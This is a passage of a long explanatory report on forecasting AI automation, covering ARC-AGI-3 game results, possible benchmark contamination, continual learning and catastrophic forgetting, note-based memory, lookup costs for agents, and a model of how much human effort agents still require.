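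GPT-6 Astra's results show even more clearly how much memory matters. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, including "none". So Astra could work out the games with little reasoning if it retained what it had already found. Failure to retain earlier findings probably also explains most of the 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra missed on the standard setup.

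Better memory alone does not explain the progress since July. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones two months later. The standard score, without the extra memory, also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models.

For a forecaster comparing AI with people, the adapted setup gives the fairer score because the human testers could remember their own thoughts. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own visible notes. The standard score is more useful for predicting how a model will cope when its software doesn't keep a full record of a long task.

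A harness can also provide help unrelated to memory. Outside researchers designed one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model's score on yet another game stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. The models scored about 99%, which shows that existing models could do much more with the right procedure. However, anyone can study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize refuses to treat scores on them as a measure of progress.

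### The gap that looked fundamental

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues published a survey of 82 approaches to ARC, in which the best scores were over 96% on ARC-AGI-1, 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on ARC-AGI-3. They found that every kind of system they studied, from hand-built program search to neural networks, did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and that frontier models had narrowed this drop only at a much higher cost per puzzle. They concluded that AI had "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", which is the ability to combine familiar rules in new ways.

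By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, and had completed the third. The limitation disappeared in eight months with the same general kind of model, so it was not fundamental in any sense useful for forecasting.

The argument had a weakness even in March, because a drop shared by all systems doesn't show that they share a permanent limit. A harder exam lowers every student's mark, including the marks of students who will pass it next year. The 13% also came from a different kind of system than the other two scores. That system, which won a 2025 preview competition, was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and then explored as widely as it could.

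Vahdati and colleagues also made a point that has lasted better. They said that rising scores on one version of the benchmark could come from better reasoning or from training aimed at it, and that no one could tell the two apart from the scores alone.

### Did the models practise on similar puzzles?

AI systems tested on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had very probably seen many similar puzzles in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt didn't mention ARC and represented colours only as numbers. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code that ARC uses, so it must have seen many ARC puzzles in training.

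A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles and solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, whether or not the companies intended it.

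Small models can get fairly far on ARC puzzles by training on the puzzles alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half using only ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden and no English text. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

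Skill at these puzzles doesn't always carry over to the games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar puzzle score, 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on the games. Some of the difference may come from the setup, which the table omits. Still, if Inkling's puzzle score came from a general ability to master unfamiliar tasks, it should have scored higher on the games.

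ARC-AGI-3 makes direct practice harder because it has only 25 public games, and its 110 private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. Astra therefore had to discover each private game's rules while playing. But developers could have trained their models on thousands of games of their own with the same kind of grid and controls, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the training data. Such training would teach a model how to explore, for example by trying each key once and watching what moves.

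That would count as preparation for the test, but it would also be a useful skill. The people in San Francisco had presumably played video games before and knew to try every button. The question is how widely the skill applies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an openly available language model that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The system had no training on the test games and learned them only by testing guesses and saving confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. The method would work for many problems, but Frieder had built and tuned the system for this competition.

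Evidence from outside ARC is encouraging but more limited. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends, although the game is similar to the well-known first *Slay the Spire*. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. Both cases suggest some transfer beyond ARC's coloured grids, but neither includes a figure for how much experience a person would need for the same task.

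### Do models generalise much worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well in competitions, and probably has the better career afterwards. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

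Sutskever accepted that evolution could explain people's advantage in seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, which their ancestors never did. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning in general, not just better priors for a few old tasks.

If the claim is about learning a new task from a few interactions, the ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against it, at least for small games with fixed rules. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished a level. Even on the standard setup, it scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, who had easier games. No model had been shown to do this when Sutskever gave the interview.

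The evidence still favours Sutskever if the claim is about how much a model gets out of its training. BabyLM entries, trained on about as many words as a child encounters, learn grammar but little else that a child learns. In StudyBench, Qwen3-8B got better at textbook exercises but hardly improved on olympiad problems about the same physics. When Šnajdr and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several languages, it improved on the varieties it had practised but got worse at translating new ones. In each case, a person would probably have gained a broader ability from the same training.

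Sutskever also explained high benchmark scores by saying that developers look at popular tests when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, so their models do better on the tests than on the work the tests are supposed to represent. ARC Prize itself says that its games have a tightly limited format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that Astra's success is not proof of AGI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought Astra looked impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key unknown is how robustly it can build models of new situations, and he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer.

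A new benchmark could help settle this if testers ran it on existing models before developers could prepare for it. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but according to Faisal it will test whether systems can invent new ideas, so a low score might reflect a lack of inventiveness rather than slow learning. A more direct test would keep the unexplained rules and still count actions, but replace the grid games with, for instance, an unfamiliar laboratory instrument or a negotiation with hidden conventions. If GPT-6.2 Astra again needed no more attempts than a person, training on grid games would be a much less likely explanation for its success.

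## Can AI systems keep learning on the job?

People at work usually keep what they learn. A frontier model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in one session, but it has to work them out again in the next unless the software around it saves what it found.

Suppose a small company hires a video editor. In the first week, the editor has to ask where the footage is and who approves the cuts. After a month, the editor knows the boss hates slow openings. After six months, the editor makes hundreds of small decisions correctly without asking, and could explain only some of them. A handbook could cover the file locations and the steps for exporting a video, but the editor's sense of which joke to keep came from many corrections and is much harder to write down.

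A model with fixed weights may learn the boss's preferences on Friday, but on Monday it has only the text that the harness saved and put back into the prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

The model lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills and knowledge during use without losing old ones. Developers could keep training the model while it works, but new training tends to damage what it could already do.

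### Why new training erases old skills

This problem, catastrophic forgetting, appears even in a model with two weights. Suppose a model predicts how many days a parcel will take:

days = *a* + *b* × *e*

Here *e* is 1 for an express parcel and 0 for a standard one, and *a* and *b* are the weights. Express parcels take two days and standard parcels take three. The developer trains the model first on express parcels only, then on standard parcels only.

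| Training so far | *a* | *b* | Express (correct: 2) | Standard (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Express, then standard | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both mixed together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

For a standard parcel, *b* is multiplied by zero, so the second round of training can change only *a*. It raises *a* to 3, which fixes the standard prediction but makes the express one wrong. The last row shows weights that get both right, but training on standard parcels alone does not move the model toward them. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces errors on the new task, and nothing in the process protects the old one. In a language model, each of billions of weights may contribute to many skills.

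A developer can prevent forgetting by freezing the model's weights, but then the model can't learn anything new. Researchers have called this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma since the 1980s. The brain seems to ease it by dividing the work between two regions. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

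Larger models don't automatically forget less. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, cites experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Repeated fine-tuning damaged their reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge, and the damage was worse in the larger models. But another study cited in the survey found that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old task.

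Mixing old examples with the new ones, as in the table's last row, works well when the developer still has the old data. In one case, models with up to 10 billion weights learned from a large body of new text with almost no forgetting because the researchers included a small share of the original text. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on someone else's answers, because the model learns from its own attempts and the training favours solutions close to how it already behaves.

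### Putting the whole job in the prompt

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to keep the weights fixed and add new information to the prompt. Models already learn well within a session. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes getting bad suggestions from a model when they started work on an essay. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

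A model might not need any other way to learn if its session never ended, but months of work could exceed the longest prompt it accepts. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. An hour of continuous speech contains roughly 12,000 tokens, so talk alone could fill 12 million. In early 2026, several models accepted at most 1 to 2 million tokens in a prompt. An hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so an editor's six months of footage could come to a billion.

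Long prompts also require a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt. At that rate, 12 million tokens would need 3.8 terabytes, while the model's weights fit in 140 gigabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, and the maximum prompt length keeps rising. However, models often get worse at using information as the prompt grows, so a longer prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will notice a relevant remark from months earlier.

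Patel also doubts that perfect records are the right goal. Llama 3's weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, roughly 35 million times less than the model stores for each token in its prompt. People forget most of what happens at work too, and they usually retain general lessons that they can apply to new cases.

### Keeping notes

Most AI products rely on notes instead. At the end of a session, or when the prompt gets too long, the model writes a summary. The harness saves it to a file and later either loads the whole file or searches it for relevant passages. Notes can also include working code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that Hou and colleagues discuss, wrote programs for tasks it had mastered and kept them in a library, so that learning a new skill could not overwrite an old one.

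Notes are easy to keep, and people can read and correct them, but a model that relies on them loses whatever it didn't write down. Patel reports that Claude Code would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because its summary omitted the reason for the change. Models in the DyadMem tests were also bad at recording what they would need later.

A collection of notes also gets harder to use as it grows. Hou and colleagues describe how searches start to return outdated entries as low-quality ones pile up, so a memory system needs a way to discard entries. A relevant-looking note can even hurt performance. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which Claude ignored a stray note about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The post predicts that newer models will keep getting better at ignoring irrelevant notes, which would improve learning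 on the job without any new method.

### Retraining on records of work

A developer can also turn experience into training data for the next version of the model:

1. The developer collects records of sessions, along with signs of success such as whether the user accepted the result.
2. It removes private details and bad examples.
3. It mixes the remaining records with older data to limit forgetting.
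4. It trains the model and checks whether any old skills have got worse.
5. It releases the new version to everyone.

The programming tool Cursor does something like learning on the job, and does it very quickly. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and learns from which ones programmers accept. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day. That volume makes up for how little the model learns from each example, and users all give the same sort of feedback on the same narrow task.

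The video editor's boss may give only a few hundred corrections in six months, on many different matters. That is enough for a person to learn from, but usually far too little to retrain a model. Poor sample efficiency in training matters little when a developer can buy more data, but it is a serious obstacle to learning on the job.

A company could use those corrections to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, because it can adjust what the model already does but would not teach the model an unrelated skill. The company may also have to retrain the adapter whenever it switches to a better base model.

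### Changing the weights during use

The most ambitious approach lets the model's weights change as it works. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network to a frozen model and updates that network's weights when the input is surprising. In Nested Learning, a later Google design, layers change at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve old knowledge.

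HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

Patel finds another method, on-policy self-distillation, more promising. It uses two copies of the same model: a teacher whose prompt contains the whole session, including the user's corrections, and a student whose prompt doesn't. The student attempts a task, and for each token it writes, the training algorithm compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave that token, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probability closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as if it remembered the session, much as Asawa and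 colleagues' model behaved as if it still had a book open.

The method doesn't need an automatic check of whether the work was good, so it could apply to jobs like video editing. It also gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. But the student can only learn what the teacher picked up from the session. If the teacher inferred the wrong reason for the boss rejecting a cut, training puts that error into the student's weights.

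Patel's more speculative idea is for a model to build a simulation of its workplace and practise in it. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than a company.

Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to run. A chip works most efficiently when it serves thousands of requests at once with the same weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel estimates that the most efficient number of simultaneous requests for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, is above 2,400. One person with a private set of weights might need more than 100 times as much computing power per request. A large firm could share its version among thousands of employees and agents, so it would probably get such learning first. An adapter small enough to swap in and out would avoid much of this expense.

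### Patel's case that the gap delays automation

Patel's June 2025 essay drew on more than a hundred hours spent building language-model tools for the podcast. Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs such as rewriting transcripts, picking clips and helping draft essays, but still hired people because people improved. They noticed their own failures and gradually learned what the audience liked, while the models stayed about as good as they were on the first day.

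Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will succeed, however good the notes become, because reading can't replace practice.

From this Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data on each task. Patel also gave two dates by which the odds were even:

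- By 2028, an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices.
- By 2032, an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An AI video editor would understand the channel as well after six months as a human one.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be a waste if models were about to learn such things on the job.

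The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects the problem to take even two more years to solve has good reason to sell Excel skills in the meantime. It is also more efficient to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepted the second point but replied that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. A biologist at a dinner had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that nobody will build a training pipeline for how one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task.

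The December essay also made the forecast more gradual. Patel expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, and human-level ability to take another 5 to 10 years. If those years are counted from the first release, the range is 2031 to 2036, which includes the earlier date of 2032. Patel compared this gradual progress to that of in-context learning, which developers were still improving years after GPT-3.

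### The replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Transformer, which reports both remarks, notes that people wondered whether Anthropic knew something that others didn't. In the quoted remarks, Amodei doesn't describe the evidence and Douglas doesn't explain what would count as satisfying.

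The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the saxophone analogy in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, build tools for it, and send the same "student" back in the same state as often as necessary. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone.

Mowshowitz suggested simpler fixes for Patel's problems. Patel could put examples of edited essays in the prompt from the start, and Claude Code could explain an improvement in a comment beside the code, which it would read before changing anything. Mowshowitz also pointed out that human employees need years of expensive training, and that hardly any company had invested as much in an AI worker. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates, apparently expecting the abilities to arrive sooner.

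The analogy understates what a model starts with. A frontier model is more like an accomplished clarinettist picking up a saxophone than someone who has never touched an instrument, and good notes could help the clarinettist a lot. But Mowshowitz's fixes need someone to notice what the model should remember and to build a way to save it. Patel's human editors did most of that themselves.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's doubts about rapid automation but disagreed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn. In a reply to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt suggested that people learn by noticing when something has gone well or badly and then changing their behaviour. AI systems could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Both weaknesses are matters of degree, so they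 could shrink steadily without a breakthrough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to take over much of AI research by then, so discoveries that would arrive in 2032 at the normal pace would come years earlier. In his December essay, Patel called that route highly implausible, because the automated researchers would have to invent a child's ability to learn without having it themselves.

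By November 2026 Patel had largely accepted this route. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts that automated AI research will produce systems as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If so, 2032 looks late for learning on the job, unless an AI could match those experts without it. Patel's view changed mainly because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, not because of progress in continual learning.

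### Did 2026 bring a satisfying solution?

By early December 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true in the sense Patel meant. In June, Patel wrote that no model had yet learned different things for different users by updating its weights. In the August predictions, continual learning was still in the future. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 could solve famous open problems in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

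Patel has a stake in the answer, having argued for this view since 2025, and one podcast's editing needs are a small sample. Someone who counts notes and long prompts as learning on the job could give Douglas partial credit. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had argued that scaling up existing systems would give results indistinguishable from how people learn.

Hou and colleagues take a position between the two. They think that the harness already does part of the work of continual learning, but by a different mechanism, and they give three reasons:

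- A person usually revises the instructions and tools, so the system isn't learning from its own experience.
- The few agents that do improve their own notes or skills are not yet stable or easy to evaluate.
- A rule file written for one project often doesn't help with another, whereas a skill in the weights transfers more easily.

The first reason matters most to a forecaster. If engineers have to write the handbook, progress depends on how many engineers a company can spare, and it will be slow in the many jobs that nobody has documented. If the system writes a good handbook itself, an employer may care little whether it learns through notes or weights. Hou and colleagues expect notes and better harnesses to approach the limit of what a general assistant can do, but not to produce a system that expands its own abilities.

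### Learning without an engineer

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" once they are in use. During development, human experts choose the data, decide what to reward and set the order of training. A toddler with a new toy makes these choices itself, switching between watching another child, trying things at random and asking an adult.

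They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does from text. It handles huge amounts of data well, but it can't select what to observe next and is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and observing the results, as in reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts. System M controls which of the other two learns, from what data and when.

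For the video editor, System M would have to detect that the boss has rejected three openings in a row, flag this as worth investigating, and compare the rejected cuts with the accepted ones. The proposal is only a plan, and Dupoux and colleagues admit that nobody has an effective way to build it at scale. They suggest imitating evolution, with a slow process that shapes the learner and a faster one in which it learns.

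Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", since all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

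Sutton believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units during training, which helps the network stay able to learn. This addresses learning new things more directly than retaining old ones, so it is unclear whether the method would preserve a frontier model's existing skills. Oak Lab says it aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Until the company shows results on a large system, this goal is better evidence of what its founders think AI lacks than of when AI will have it.

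### Measuring improvement during use

Most memory tests check whether a system can recall something from an earlier session. An employer would rather know whether it does the hundredth task better than the first. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because the later tasks may be easier. A tester can run the same sequence twice, once with the agent's memory intact and once wiping it before every task:

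gain from experience = score with memory − score with memory wiped

If an agent completes 70% of the last 20 expense claims with its memory and 45% without it, experience raised its success rate by 25 percentage points. The tester should also retest the earliest kind of claim to check for forgetting. If the agent handled 90% of those correctly in January and only 75% in June, forgetting lowered its success rate on them by 15 points.

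*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports one of the clearest results of 2026, using five years of maintenance records from the engineering company Bosch that covered 25 product configurations. Each time a new configuration entered production, the prediction models had to learn it while still working for the older ones. Bosch's machines produced too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

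So continual learning can already be useful when the task is fixed and the right data keeps arriving. But Bosch's models only had to make one kind of prediction, and engineers had decided in advance what the models should learn, whereas a video editor has to use a boss's passing remarks to work out what to learn.

A language-model agent's own earlier work can also get in its way. *SlopCodeBench*, a 2026 benchmark in Gwern's *‘continual learning’ directory*, measures how coding agents get worse over long tasks with repeated rounds of work. A person who joins a software project usually gets faster as they learn the code, so an agent that gets worse on the same project lacks a human ability, and a test of separate tasks would miss this.

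A good test should also change the rules partway through. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) that researchers have focused too much on preventing forgetting, because retaining old knowledge can slow learning when the world changes. If a company lowers its meal allowance from $50 to $40 in April, an agent that perfectly remembers January's claims may keep approving $50 dinners. The tester should count how many claims the agent gets wrong before it adopts the new limit, then check that it still remembers how to file a claim.

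## Can AI do human work without the missing abilities?

A missing ability prevents AI from doing a job only if there is no other way to do it. Chess programs beat the world champion without a grandmaster's intuition by examining millions of positions a second. Similarly, an agent that forgets everything between sessions might replace someone valued for what they remember, if it can look up what that person knows.

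### Looking things up instead of remembering them

Suppose an account manager at a packaging firm has dealt with a hospital for eight months. The hospital asks for the discount it got on its last rush order. The manager remembers the figure and replies in two minutes. At $60 an hour, the reply costs the firm $2.

An agent without that memory has to search the firm's emails and invoices. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to prices quoted by Mowshowitz. If the search narrows the records to 60,000 tokens, and the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and reply, the answer costs

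(0.06 × $8) + (0.003 × $40) = $0.60

A model that remembered the hospital would read only the request, perhaps 1,000 tokens, and cost about $0.13. Searching costs nearly five times as much, but still less than a third of what the manager costs. Models need memory less than people do because they read so cheaply. A newly hired person couldn't work this way, because 60,000 tokens is about 45,000 words, or three hours of reading.

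The saving disappears if the search is imprecise. At these prices, the agent costs as much as the manager once it reads 235,000 tokens, and reading an account's entire 3 million tokens would cost $24 per question. Mistakes can cost even more. If the agent gets the discount wrong in one more case out of every hundred than the manager does, and each error costs $500, that adds $5 to the average cost of a reply. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

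More searching doesn't help if nobody wrote the information down. Perhaps the last discount was an apology for a late delivery, agreed by phone. The invoice shows 12% without the reason, so the agent offers 12% again. The agent also searches only when something prompts it. When the warehouse moves its deliveries to Fridays, the manager remembers that the hospital can't unload on Fridays and objects, but nothing prompts the agent to check. The firm could record its calls and have the agent check every schedule change against every account, but it would have to pay for more computing.

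OpenAI's researchers seem to have made a similar substitution. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions, while colleagues reported that coding agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's research systems. The people who ran the sessions knew those systems from experience, whereas the agents presumably work out each problem afresh by reading code and logs. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

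### Are people the right yardstick?

If machines can do a job in their own way, a list of human abilities may be the wrong starting point for predicting AI progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, February 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, and he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

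Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with it could learn to outperform people at every important task they do, and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard, because it treats a limited set of human abilities as general and leaves out everything beyond them.

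Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would succeed in every possible environment. In their view the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

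The reply is sound, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle what "general" means. It matters more that a list of human abilities can mislead, because it includes abilities that a machine may not need, such as remembering a customer, and omits abilities that people lack, such as reading 45,000 words in moments or running a thousand copies of oneself.

However, the proposed measure, speed of learning, is also one of the most important items on the list of human abilities. People still learn many kinds of work from far fewer corrections than AI systems need, so a forecaster who tracked only speed of learning would still be measuring the gap that Patel describes, but would no longer assume that a machine must also match people at everything else.

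Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a proof that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weak support for this because it averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern and would never be worth money to anyone. Human jobs have much in common, and the leading models of late 2026 are generalists that write code, read charts and play unfamiliar games. A specialised model may still do one of these jobs more cheaply.

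Comparing machines with people is also still the right way to judge whether a machine can take over an existing job without changes to the job. Employers designed these jobs for workers who can remember what happened last week and notice when something looks odd. Without these abilities, a machine can do nine-tenths of a job better than any person and still need someone to do the rest.

### How one gap could hold up a whole job

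Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this worry into a model. A task consists of *E* decisions. For some share of them, written *ν*, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces the agent can manage. Total human effort *H* is then

*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

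where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. The scaling claim is that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents shrink the number in brackets, but a task twice as long still takes twice as much of the person's time. The only escape is for all four terms to reach zero, at which point the agent needs just the initial request. Liang predicts nothing in between.

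Liang simulated several agents, and the settings for two of them show where the effort goes. Both are unable to predict what the person wants in 30% of decisions. The better agent makes fewer mistakes and catches 80% of those it makes. One unit of effort is what it takes to specify one decision.

| Human effort per decision | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is wanted | 0.30 | 0.30 |
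| Checking | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correcting | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The better agent removes nearly all the correcting, so most of the person's remaining work is explaining. Even an agent that never made a mistake would leave the person with 0.30 per decision, because they would still have to explain what they wanted.

The result depends on five assumptions:

- **Decisions are independent.** If one instruction settles many later decisions, human effort could grow somewhat more slowly than the task.
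- **Each decision is either novel or routine, in fixed proportions.** Liang argues that partly predictable decisions would blur this line without changing the scaling, since each would still have some chance of needing a person.
- **Someone has to inspect the work.** Automatic tests or formal proofs could remove most of this effort.
- **People know what they want from the start.** In exploratory work they find out as they go, which keeps them even more involved.
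- **The agent doesn't learn during the task.** If it did, it could need fewer and fewer instructions.

Liang considers the last assumption the most likely to fail. Suppose the chance that the agent needs an instruction falls to 1/2 at the second decision, 1/3 at the third and so on. On average, it would need about seven or eight instructions in the first 1,000 decisions and less than one in the next 1,000. If 30% of decisions were always novel, it would need 300 instructions in each 1,000. Researchers could test the claim by giving people and agents projects of very different lengths and timing the people. If human effort grew much more slowly than project length, the model would be wrong.

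Liang's simulations can't provide this test. Growth was proportional in every case, but as Liang acknowledges, this only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Two of the assumptions already have evidence against them. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games while playing them, so agents do learn within some tasks. And a mathematician who asks for a proof will usually accept any valid one, so a one-sentence request tells the agent enough about what the person wants to guide thousands of steps, however original. In Liang's model, work is "novel" if the agent can't guess the person's wishes, whether or not anyone has done it before. This helps explain Patel's complaint that an AI model could solve famous open problems and still not edit videos, where the boss has a preference about every cut.

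Proportional growth in human effort may also matter less than it seems. In another of Liang's simulations, an agent that could infer 99% of what the person wanted cut human effort from 1.05 to 0.06 per decision. The effort still doubled when the task doubled, but one person could do the work of about seventeen. So a single missing ability can prevent a job from being fully automated for years, even as AI takes over most of the work.

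### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work since February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data on an earlier set of forecasts. The draft left out some of the questions and explained results without evidence. The researcher gave about forty comments over two rounds, but new errors appeared as old ones went away, and starting from scratch seemed easier. In Liang's terms, checking and correcting the draft took more work than the agent saved.

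The same article describes how a job can remain after parts of it are automated. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If a model wrote better ones, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so a forecast that treats a job as "just doing Y" will tend to predict too early a date for its automation.

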